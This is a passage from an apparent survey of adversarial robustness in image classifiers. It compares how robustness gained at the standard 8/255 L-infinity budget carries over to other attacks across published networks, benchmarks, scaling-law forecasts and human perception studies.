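Here L_T and L_S are the losses on new images under each threat model, and L̂_S is the loss under S on the training images. The first part comes from the new kinds of attack. The second is the familiar problem that a network does worse on pictures it hasn't seen. To bound the first part, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and defined the variation of h as the greatest distance an attacker can put between two versions of the same image, averaged over images:

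$$\mathcal{V}(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

If the final classifier magnifies differences in features by a factor of at most σ, and the loss magnifies differences in the classifier's output by a factor of at most ρ, then the new kinds of attack can add at most ρσ𝒱(h, T) to the loss. For example, with σ = 2, ρ = 1 and a variation of 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 1.

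The defender doesn't know T and so can't measure 𝒱(h, T). The method works only if low variation under S guarantees low variation under T. There is no such guarantee if S contains only the original image, because the variation under S is then zero for every network, whatever its variation under T. For linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions enormously more than others, Dai and colleagues proved that the variation under a union of two norm balls is at most a constant times the variation under one of them. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks trained on L-infinity attacks. The variation at 16/255 was bounded by a linear function of the variation at 8/255, with a modest slope.

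#### Training for low variation

Their method, variation regularization, adds the variation under S to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\right]$$

PGD finds x′ and x″ by moving both at once to increase the distance between their features. In the main experiments, h is the whole network up to its raw output scores. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises variation, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training.

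All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the 12/255, L2 and warp columns, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under both that column's attack and the attack at 8/255. The last column covers all of these attacks and recolouring.

| Network | λ | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | Warp | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0 | 79.67 | 44.36 | 26.14 | 30.82 | 7.31 | 4.35 |
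| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 77.80 | 45.42 | 28.41 | 32.08 | 10.57 | 6.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 12.59 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0 | 85.93 | 49.86 | 28.73 | 20.89 | 2.28 | 1.10 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.7 | 72.73 | 49.94 | 35.11 | 22.30 | 25.33 | 14.72 |

Variation regularization multiplied the ResNet-18's union accuracy by five and the WideResNet's by thirteen, but both models still failed against at least one attack on more than 85% of images. Most of the improvement was against warping, with some at 12/255 and almost none under L2. Clean accuracy fell by about 10 points for the ResNet-18 and about 13 for the WideResNet.

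Almost none of this shows up in the standard test. The WideResNet's accuracy at 8/255 rose by 0.08 points, while its union accuracy rose by 13.6. With ordinary adversarial training, the three networks rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The WideResNet is best at 8/255 and worst on the union, and VGG-16 is the reverse. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a higher score at 8/255 can go with less robustness to other attacks.

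Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very loose, so it may not predict how much loss an unknown attack will cause. They also combined variation regularization with PAT, without lowering clean accuracy. PAT depends heavily on its distance limit. With a limit of 1, the AlexNet version has the 27.8% union accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues reported, but with a limit of 0.5 it has only 2.1%, hardly better than L-infinity training. Adding variation regularization at the smaller limit raised union accuracy to 24.9% and kept clean accuracy at 85.1%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. At the larger limit, it raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% and union accuracy by one point.

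## Comparisons across many published models

Researchers can test whether gains at 8/255 carry over among stronger networks than those in the training experiments by running the same attacks on published networks, using the same test images. Scionis and colleagues did this in July 2026 with 30 networks and four norms. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used several hundred networks and added warping and recolouring attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) used 16 networks and 180 attacks.

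Among networks trained on L-infinity attacks, those with higher scores at 8/255 usually also do better at larger L-infinity budgets and under L2 attacks. The score predicts L1 robustness much less well, and it barely predicts robustness to warping.

### Thirty networks under four norms

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 networks come from L-infinity training, four from L2, two from L0 and one from L1. The remaining CIFAR-10 network, by Maini and colleagues, was trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity together. All ten ImageNet networks come from L-infinity training.

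To get whole robustness curves, Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation. They built one of these themselves by adapting APGD from AutoAttack. For each image, it works roughly like this:

1. It uses the gradient to estimate how far away the nearest wrong answer is, and sets the budget to that distance.
2. It takes a gradient step and pulls the result back inside the budget.
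3. If the network now gets the image wrong, the attack shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise it enlarges the budget.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 500 times, changing the budget less and less.

They combined several such attacks using a program that started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever one improved the results most per unit of computation. They chose the combinations on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13, where the combinations came almost as close to the best results of the full set of attacks as they had on the first 17. The largest combination uses up to 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image.

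More computation can only lower a network's measured curve, so a tester can reject a new network early if its curve after a short test is already below a competing network's curve after a full test. But all of the attacks rely on gradients, so the curves could still overstate the robustness of a network with masked gradients.

### How much of a gain carries over

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly for eight of the 20 networks. The L1-trained network is by Jiang, Liu and colleagues and is unrelated to RAMP.

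| Network | Trained on | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 51.0 | 59.3 | 4.7 |
| Addepalli | L-infinity | 51.1 | 58.4 | 16.5 |
| Rade | L-infinity | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| Gowal | L-infinity | 66.5 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Wang | L-infinity | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| Engstrom | L2 | 29.6 | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| Jiang | L1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

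Wang's L-infinity network is 16.8 points more accurate than Engstrom's at 8/255, 11.8 points more accurate under L2 attacks and 6.6 points more accurate under L1. About 70% of the gain therefore carries over to L2 and 39% to L1. Wang's network makes 34% fewer errors than Engstrom's at 8/255 and 29% fewer under L2, but only 7% fewer under L1.

The L1 result also depends on which network is the starting point. Addepalli's network has nearly the same accuracy at 8/255 as Engstrom's but more than three times the accuracy under L1 attacks. L1 accuracy falls by 5.2 points from Addepalli's network to Wang's, while L2 accuracy still rises by 12.7 points.

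Using all the L-infinity-trained networks is safer. One of the twelve scored 0% under all three attacks, which leaves eleven. Among these, the correlation between accuracy at 8/255 and accuracy under L2 attacks is 0.87, and each extra point at 8/255 goes with about 0.6 points under L2. The correlation with L1 accuracy is 0.03. Without Addepalli's network, which was trained with budgets of up to 16/255, the two correlations are 0.81 and 0.52. Eleven networks are therefore too few to show whether a better score at 8/255 brings any L1 robustness, but none has more than 16.5% accuracy under L1 attacks.

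The norm used in training affects accuracy under L1 attacks far more than accuracy at 8/255. Of Rade's two ResNet-18 networks, the one trained on L2 attacks scores 13.5 points lower at 8/255 than the one trained on L-infinity attacks, but 37.8 points higher under L1. All four L2-trained networks have at least 26% accuracy under L1 attacks, more than any L-infinity-trained network.

For the ten ImageNet networks, all from L-infinity training, accuracy at the standard L-infinity budget of 4/255 correlates highly (0.88) with accuracy under L1 attacks with a budget of 40. But the networks fall into two groups, one with L1 accuracy below 9% and the other above 34%, and accuracy at 4/255 does not always indicate which group a network is in. A network by Chen and Lee and one by Debenedetti and colleagues reach 45.2% and 46.0% at 4/255, but 8.6% and 36.0% under L1 attacks.

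### An index for the whole curve

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under their robustness curves. Their Defense Optimality Index is

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho^{*}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}$$

Here ρ_f is the robustness curve of network f. The curve ρ*, called the defence frontier, is that of an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best real network in the comparison. The upper limit ε_max is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

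The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, because each image counts towards the curve's height until the budget reaches that image's distance. The index is therefore a network's average distance divided by the frontier's average distance.

In the imaginary five-image test from the beginning, the distances were 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 for model A and 0, 9, 9, 9 and 10 for model B, in steps of 1/255. Their averages are 6.4 and 7.4. Taking the larger distance for each image gives a frontier of 0, 9, 9, 9 and 14, with an average of 8.2. The index is the model's average divided by the frontier's, which is 6.4/8.2, or 78%, for A and 7.4/8.2, or 90%, for B.

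Adding a network to the comparison can raise the frontier and so lower every other network's index, but it cannot change the order of those networks, which depends only on their average distances. Moving an image's nearest adversarial example from 20/255 to 24/255 raises the index as much as moving it from 6/255 to 10/255, although only the second change affects accuracy at 8/255.

The table gives the index for seven of the CIFAR-10 networks, in percent, with the rank among all 20 in brackets.

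| Network | Trained on | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | L-infinity | 87.7 (1) | 54.2 (16) | 25.5 (14) | 36.0 (13) |
| Wang | L-infinity | 83.7 (3) | 59.5 (8) | 28.0 (10) | 36.3 (12) |
| Rade | L-infinity | 70.7 (9) | 56.4 (13) | 24.2 (16) | 23.5 (19) |
| Rade | L2 | 54.5 (12) | 82.0 (1) | 64.1 (2) | 50.1 (5) |
| Jiang | L1 | 43.3 (16) | 73.9 (3) | 81.9 (1) | 63.4 (3) |
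| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 45.6 (15) | 60.4 (7) | 60.0 (3) | 64.6 (2) |
| Zhong (TRADES) | L0 | 13.5 (18) | 19.9 (18) | 17.3 (18) | 72.2 (1) |

The network that ranks first under L-infinity ranks in the bottom half under every other norm. The top eleven networks under L-infinity were all trained on L-infinity attacks, while the top six under L1 were all trained on something else. On ImageNet, three networks by Singh and colleagues rank in the top four under all four norms, so a network can do well under several norms without being trained on them.

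### When curves cross

Scionis and colleagues also measured how AutoAttack's ranking of networks changes with the budget. Over the range of budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places under L-infinity.

Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a robustness ranking turns into a ranking by clean accuracy as the budget approaches zero, and nobody expects the most robust network to have the best clean accuracy. Changes above the standard budget matter more for carry-over, because they affect how much of a lead on the leaderboard remains against a slightly stronger attacker. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Wang's network is about 12 points more accurate than Maini's, but their curves cross at a larger budget and Maini's has the slightly higher index.

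The choice of budget has also misled researchers about which architectures are more robust. One ImageNet study found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while another found no difference. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to the studies' different budgets, and uses robustness curves for its own comparison of 55 networks.

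L-infinity curves must cross more often than Scionis and colleagues report. They say they observed only one L-infinity case in which the order flips beyond the standard budget, a pair of ImageNet networks. But Wang's network has higher accuracy than Gowal's at 8/255 (67.8% against 66.5%) and a lower index (83.7% against 87.7%). If Wang's curve were at least as high as Gowal's at every budget, the area under it would be at least as large, so the two curves must cross somewhere.

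The two networks' accuracy curves almost certainly cross above 8/255. Li and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two networks, and Wang's was also more accurate on unmodified images, at 92.4% against 88.7% for Gowal's. If the curves crossed only below 8/255, Gowal's network would have to overtake Wang's and fall behind again within that short interval, while gaining enough to have the larger total area under its curve. It is far more likely that Wang's network withstands attacks at 8/255 on slightly more images, while Gowal's withstands much larger perturbations on many of the images it classifies correctly.

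The index and accuracy at the standard budget also give opposite orders for two other CIFAR-10 pairs and four ImageNet pairs. In one ImageNet pair, the networks' accuracies at 4/255 differ by a single image, so their order there means little. Some of the ImageNet curves may also cross below the standard budget.

Accuracy at a single budget can miss much of the difference between two networks, even when it ranks them in the same order as the L-infinity index. Addepalli's and Engstrom's L-infinity networks have accuracies of 51.1% and 51.0% at 8/255, but their L-infinity indices are 69.3% and 62.5%. On average, an attacker has to change an image about 11% more to fool Addepalli's network.

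### Hundreds of networks and six unseen attacks

Li and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence and the most favourable case for carry-over. They collected 706 networks, including 396 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Of these 396, they took 66 from RobustBench and others from published papers, and trained the rest themselves, using 20 architectures and several kinds of adversarial training. Before looking for trends, they excluded as weak any network whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 percentage points.

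The networks trained at 8/255 faced six attacks they had not seen in training:

- L-infinity attacks at 12/255
- L2 attacks at 0.5
- smooth warping
- recolouring
- LPA, the stronger of Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks on the LPIPS perceptual distance
- PPGD, a projected version of the same kind of attack

MM5 replaced AutoAttack for the norm-bounded attacks because running AutoAttack on so many networks would have taken too long. MM5 is about 32 times faster, and its results on the RobustBench networks differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

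For each unseen attack, they fitted a straight line that predicts a network's accuracy under that attack from its accuracy at 8/255. R², the share of the variation between networks that the line accounts for, is 1 if every network lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the overall average. R² was above 0.7 for both norm-bounded attacks, and higher for the larger L-infinity budget than for L2. Accuracy under recolouring also followed accuracy at 8/255 well, but the link was weak for PPGD, and R² was close to 0 for LPA and warping.

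This list omits L1 attacks, and data on the eleven networks from *Adversarial Frontiers* suggest that including them would have made the results look worse. Training experiments had also already found the best carry-over for a group of perturbations that includes the list's two norm-bounded attacks.

#### What the trend predicts

Li and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts a network's average accuracy under all six attacks from its accuracy at 8/255. Their published predictions imply a slope of about 0.47 and an intercept of about 4.8 percentage points, so the line predicts an average of about 33% for a network with 60% accuracy at 8/255.

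If the trend continued, a network with 100% accuracy at 8/255 would average only 52% under the six unseen attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that improving the standard score with existing methods is unlikely to produce high robustness to unseen attacks. For the leaderboard, the same trend predicts an average of 25% for the 2018 entry and 39% for the 2024 record-holder, a gain of 14 points, compared with a gain of 30 points at 8/255.

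Even this forecast may be optimistic for the strongest networks. The table compares some measured averages with the line's predictions.

| Network | 8/255 | Six unseen attacks | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 |
| Bai, two networks combined | 69.5 | 46.7 | 37.3 |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
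| Pang, WideResNet-34-20 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 30.0 |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.6 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| Wong, ResNet-18 | 43.3 | 24.8 | 25.0 |

Of the ten networks with the highest accuracy at 8/255, eight fall below the line. R² also fell considerably for recolouring and for L2 when Li and colleagues removed more of the weaker networks. The standard score is therefore a less reliable guide among the best published networks, where people would most want to use it.

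#### Networks far above the line

Pang's network ranks only 70th at 8/255, but its average under the unseen attacks is 16 points above the prediction. It uses hypersphere embedding, which rescales the network's features and final weights to a fixed length. Bai's combined network exceeds its prediction by 9 points, the max-margin training of Ding and colleagues by 11, and variation regularization by nearly 7. Li and colleagues regard these methods as the most promising way to exceed the prediction.

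These outliers need stronger tests. Li and colleagues checked their norm-bounded attack against AutoAttack, but report no similar check for their warping, recolouring or LPIPS attacks. The norm-bounded attack slightly overstated the robustness of two networks, including the max-margin network, so the researchers had to use a stronger version. If the other attacks were also too weak against unusual networks, some of the extra robustness may not be real.

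A network trained with perceptual adversarial training and variation regularization had the best average accuracy over the six attacks, 47.8%, 12 points more than Wang's larger network. It would do badly on the leaderboard because its accuracy at 8/255 is only 29.4%. Two of the six attacks are LPIPS attacks, which this network was trained on, so the test was easier for it than for networks trained only at 8/255.

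### Measuring networks against specialists

An average over different attacks depends on how strong each one is. Dai and colleagues tried to correct for this in their benchmark. They tested 16 networks on CIFAR-10 under nine types of attack: L1, L2, L-infinity, two kinds of warping, recolouring, LPIPS attacks and two attacks on the JPEG-compressed image. They used 20 strengths of each, up to almost 0.1 (about 25/255) for L-infinity, 2.5 for L2 and 30 for L1.

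For each of the 180 combinations, they also trained specialists, three ResNet-18 networks that learned to resist exactly that attack at that strength. A network's competitiveness ratio on attack P is

$$\mathrm{CR}(P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

where acc is the network's accuracy and acc* is the specialists' average accuracy. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average ratio over all 180 attacks, the other by their lowest. Large networks can score above 100 on an attack, because the specialists are small.

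The ratio resembles the UAR score of Kang and colleagues, but it drops more when accuracy collapses at high strengths. UAR sums the accuracies at all strengths before dividing, which gave 67 in the earlier warping example. Dividing at each strength and then averaging gives 54, and the lowest ratio is 0.

The highest average was 67.76. Two networks stood out for combining a high average with high clean accuracy, and both used extra training data. One came from Madaan and colleagues' training on several norms, and the other from L2 training by Rebuffi and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues' L-infinity network ranked only seventh, though it had the best score of all 16 against elastic warping, at just 38.48. A network from perceptual adversarial training had the best score against the other kind of warping, at 50.35. The two kinds of warping were generally the hardest types of attack, which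 fits the lack of correlation Li and colleagues found for warping.

The highest worst-case score was 3.30, so every network had less than a thirtieth of the specialists' accuracy under at least one attack. Dai and colleagues point out that this is worse than guessing. A program that always answered "cat" would be right on 10% of the images under any attack, so it would score at least 10, higher than any of the 16 networks. The result shows that each network has a serious weakness, but the lowest of 180 ratios is a poor way to choose between them.

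In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes with perceptual adversarial training. The two smaller networks generally had higher average and worst-case scores than the two larger ones. Dai and colleagues also report that larger networks don't always help with L2 or L-infinity training. Adding a million synthetic images raised a ResNet-18's average score to 69.14 but did not raise its worst-case score. This experiment used weaker norm-bounded attacks than the leaderboard, so the 69.14 is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 67.76. Longer training also raised the average score, but it lowered the worst-case score because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic warping.

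### What causes the differences between networks

Published networks differ in many ways at once, so a correlation across them can't separate the causes of a gain. Wang's network is newer than Engstrom's and was trained on many synthetic images with a different method. The extra images could account for both the 16.8-point gain at 8/255 and the smaller gains under L2 and L1. A method that raised the 8/255 score in some other way might have no effect under L1.

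Some of the networks in Li and colleagues' collection come from the same paper and differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them is fairer. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy at 8/255 and in average accuracy under the six unseen attacks. TrivialAugment applies a random alteration, such as a rotation or a colour change, to each training image.

| Change | 8/255 | Six unseen attacks |
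|---|---|---|
| Larger network: WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Larger network: WideResNet-28-10 to 106-16 | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Synthetic images added, WideResNet-70-16 | +9.0 | +4.3 |
| Real images added, WideResNet-70-16 | +8.8 | +4.6 |
| TrivialAugment instead of random cropping, WideResNet-34-10 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| TrivialAugment instead of random cropping, vision transformer | −0.4 | +3.0 |

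About half of the gain from extra images carried over, but almost none of the gain from larger networks did. With TrivialAugment, the transformer became more robust to unseen attacks while its standard score fell slightly. How much of a gain at 8/255 carries over therefore depends on how researchers achieved it. The models with record scores combine larger networks with more images, so a single slope for all networks can overstate how much one improvement carries over and understate how much another does.

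Accuracy at 8/255 can also correlate strongly with accuracy under another attack even when the networks have very little robustness to that attack. If every network's accuracy under the other attack were a tenth of its accuracy at 8/255, R² would be 1, and the standard test would predict the order of the networks perfectly. But a network with 74% accuracy at 8/255 would get more than 92% of images wrong under the other attack. Judging whether robustness carries over therefore requires the slope and the actual accuracies as well as the correlation.

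None of the three comparisons includes the record-holding models of 2024 and 2025, which reached 73.71% and 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255. The two most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 both have 67.8%, and the most robust one in Li and colleagues' ranking has 70.7%.

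## Human studies of whether 8/255 preserves the label

Robust accuracy is scored on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what a picture shows. Goodfellow's case for norm balls depends on the same assumption, which can only be checked by having people look at attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for their network that set the 2024 record of 73.71% under AutoAttack. They estimate that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked test images correctly, and that networks trained by current methods would level off at about the same figure.

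### The predicted plateau

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images. They varied the quality of the images too, and measured it by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is 0 when the two match. For perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas is

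$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data set grow, but the 0.48 stays. With worse images the floor is higher. It is 0.56 for one of their best generators, which has an FID of 1.76.

They converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

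$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times \text{loss}$$

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau. A loss of 0.56 gives about 84%, so unlimited images from that generator would not be enough to reach 90%. (These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack figures tend to be about a point lower.)

The formulas also show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. All of them imply that the previous record-holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and got 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Their record network has 366 million parameters and took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. At 10²⁵ operations, the formula predicts about 86% with perfect images and 80% with images from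 the generator mentioned above. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

That estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from experiments with one family of networks and one training method. The floor is also uncertain. A second formula, fitted to more of the same training runs, puts it at 0.52, which corresponds to 87% on the same line. The transformer that reached 74.97% in 2025 is outside the family the formulas describe, so its result doesn't test them.

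### Three people and 2,629 images

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked and clean versions of each of these images and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at home or in the office over several days. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

The human accuracy of about 90% comes from the following calculation:

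1. Assume that people would be right on all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly.
2. Add the average number of the other 2,629 that the three people got right, which works out at about 1,675, or 64%.
3. Divide the total, 9,046, by 10,000 to get 90.46%.

Nobody looked at the 7,371 images in the first step, and people would surely have missed a few of them. But the calculation also attributes every human mistake to the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. This implies that the raters were right on only 85% to 89% of the clean images, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or percentage points. People would therefore have lost about 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points without any attack.

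A separate count by Bartoldson and colleagues found less damage. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. In the rest, they could not make out any clear object. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

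Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that three colleagues who knew they were looking at attacked images are a small and unusual sample. They put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimate. They also attacked a test image of a horse with the weaker, 10-step PGD they use in training, and the result looked partly like a horse and partly like a dog. This suggests that adversarial training may sometimes teach a network the wrong label.

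They take the agreement between the plateau and the human score as support for both, but it may be a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. The plateau is for networks facing attacks designed against them, whereas the people were shown attacks designed against the network. Attacks designed against human vision would presumably have fooled people more often.

### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

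An attacker can change an ordinary network's answer with faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so the picture still looks the same. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to many of these patterns. The attacks that still work have to alter things that people also rely on, such as edges and textures. If so, invalid images should make up a growing share of successful attacks as networks become more robust.

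Three studies measured how such attacks affect people, all using photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10. They are *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), and *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023).

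| Study | Budget | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | L-infinity, 32/255 | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | L-infinity, 2/255 to 16/255 | unlimited | at 2/255, 52% of choices went the attacker's way (chance is 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2, 30 | 200 ms | about 90% of answers left the original class |

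Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ordinary networks at once and showed the attacked pictures to 38 people, who had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but stops it lining up with the picture. They judged that the pictures generally kept their class for anyone with time to look. The effect size in the table comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who report an experiment with the same budget and participant numbers, apparently the same data. When they removed the time limit for cats and dogs, people still misclassified 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls, a small effect for four times the usual budget.

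In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed an omelette. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. The attack influenced people more as the budget grew, but always much less than it influenced networks. At 2/255, a network the attack had not been designed for chose the intended picture 85.3% of the time. When people classified a single picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. So a perturbation can sway a close comparison without changing the label people usually give.

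Gaziv and colleagues tested the effect of adversarial training by attacking versions of the same network with and without it, then having 119 people sort the resulting images into nine classes. Attacks on the ordinary network barely changed people's answers. Attacks with the same budget on an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Random noise of this size does not stop people recognising objects, so the direction of the perturbation matters much more than its size.

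This is strong evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is too large. Changing every value in a picture of that size by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12, and Gaziv and colleagues allowed about two and a half times that distance. They also mostly used L2 limits, and found that networks trained on L-infinity attacks were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class. A 32 by 32 picture has far fewer pixels to show an animal with, which may be why 8/255 is sometimes enough on CIFAR-10.

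*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) provides some newer evidence at 8/255 itself. Fort defends a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. Other researchers had reported breaking it almost completely, but their code started each round from the previous round's output, so the perturbations could grow to 160/255. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He then showed a lecture audience two of the attacked images that had fooled the classifier. Most people agreed with its mistakes, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. Fort writes that such cases are not infrequent, but the audience saw only two selected images and chose from a short list of answers, so their responses can't show how common these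 cases are.

Addepalli and colleagues take the opposite view, calling attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imperceptible and saying the label first changes at around 16/255. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) raises a similar doubt about 16/255 on ImageNet, where an attack on a robust network erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background. Both papers rely on example pictures instead of human raters. Addepalli and colleagues' networks were also much less robust than the 2024 record-holder, so attackers had less need to change what the pictures showed.

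### Norms and what people notice

Even if attacks on ordinary networks preserve the label, the ball may contain other images whose label has changed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, searched for such images using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each of 399 people classified only one kind of image: originals, ordinary adversarial examples, or images changed by a similarly small amount but designed to mislead people as well. If the group that saw an original and the group that saw its altered version label them differently, the two images cannot look alike, so the researchers did not need to ask anyone how similar they seemed.

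On MNIST, after about 4% of the pixels were changed, people were likely to get only 3% of the digits right. Sharif and colleagues conclude from their studies of L0, L2 and L-infinity that a small distance does not guarantee that two images look alike. They stress that their conclusion is about which images a distance limit allows, and that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible.

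A small L-infinity distance isn't necessary to preserve the label either, as the experiments with rotations and shifts showed. Sharif and colleagues report distances of at least 0.87, about 28 times 8/255, for slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures of a dog and a horse.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured when people first notice a change, which happens well before they would change the label. Participants strengthened a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different, and the study analysed the answers of 42 of them. On a photograph of a cat, the median threshold was 35/255 for a block of 8 by 12 pixels and 12/255 for a block of 101 by 101. If L-infinity matched perception, the threshold would be the same for every kind of change.

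They then ruled out every other norm of this type with one comparison. They changed the red value of 288 pixels, either scattered at random or around the cat's eyes. If each value moves by the same amount, the two changes have the same size under every pixel norm. But people needed 62 steps to notice the scattered pixels and 37 to notice the ones around the eyes.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

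### Networks that ignore too much

If a change within the ball turns a 3 into an 8, a network that still answers "3" passes the robustness test even though that answer is now wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call the changed image an invariance-based adversarial example. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable under perturbation but useless as a classifier.

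Jacobsen and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits without using any network:

1. They took a digit and searched the training set for one with a different label.
2. They rotated, shifted and stretched the candidates to find the one that came closest to the original digit.
3. They changed the original to look more like that candidate, within the allowed budget.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unmodified digits. The human label changed for 55% of the L0 alterations, which changed about 26 pixels on average, and for 21% of the L-infinity alterations, which had a budget of 0.3. On the images whose label had changed, networks trained to be robust matched the human label less than 58% of the time for L0 and less than 5% for L-infinity. The networks that were most robust in the usual sense were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues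 extended this work in 2020. Addepalli and colleagues summarise it as showing that a network that is too robust at large budgets risks missing real changes of class.

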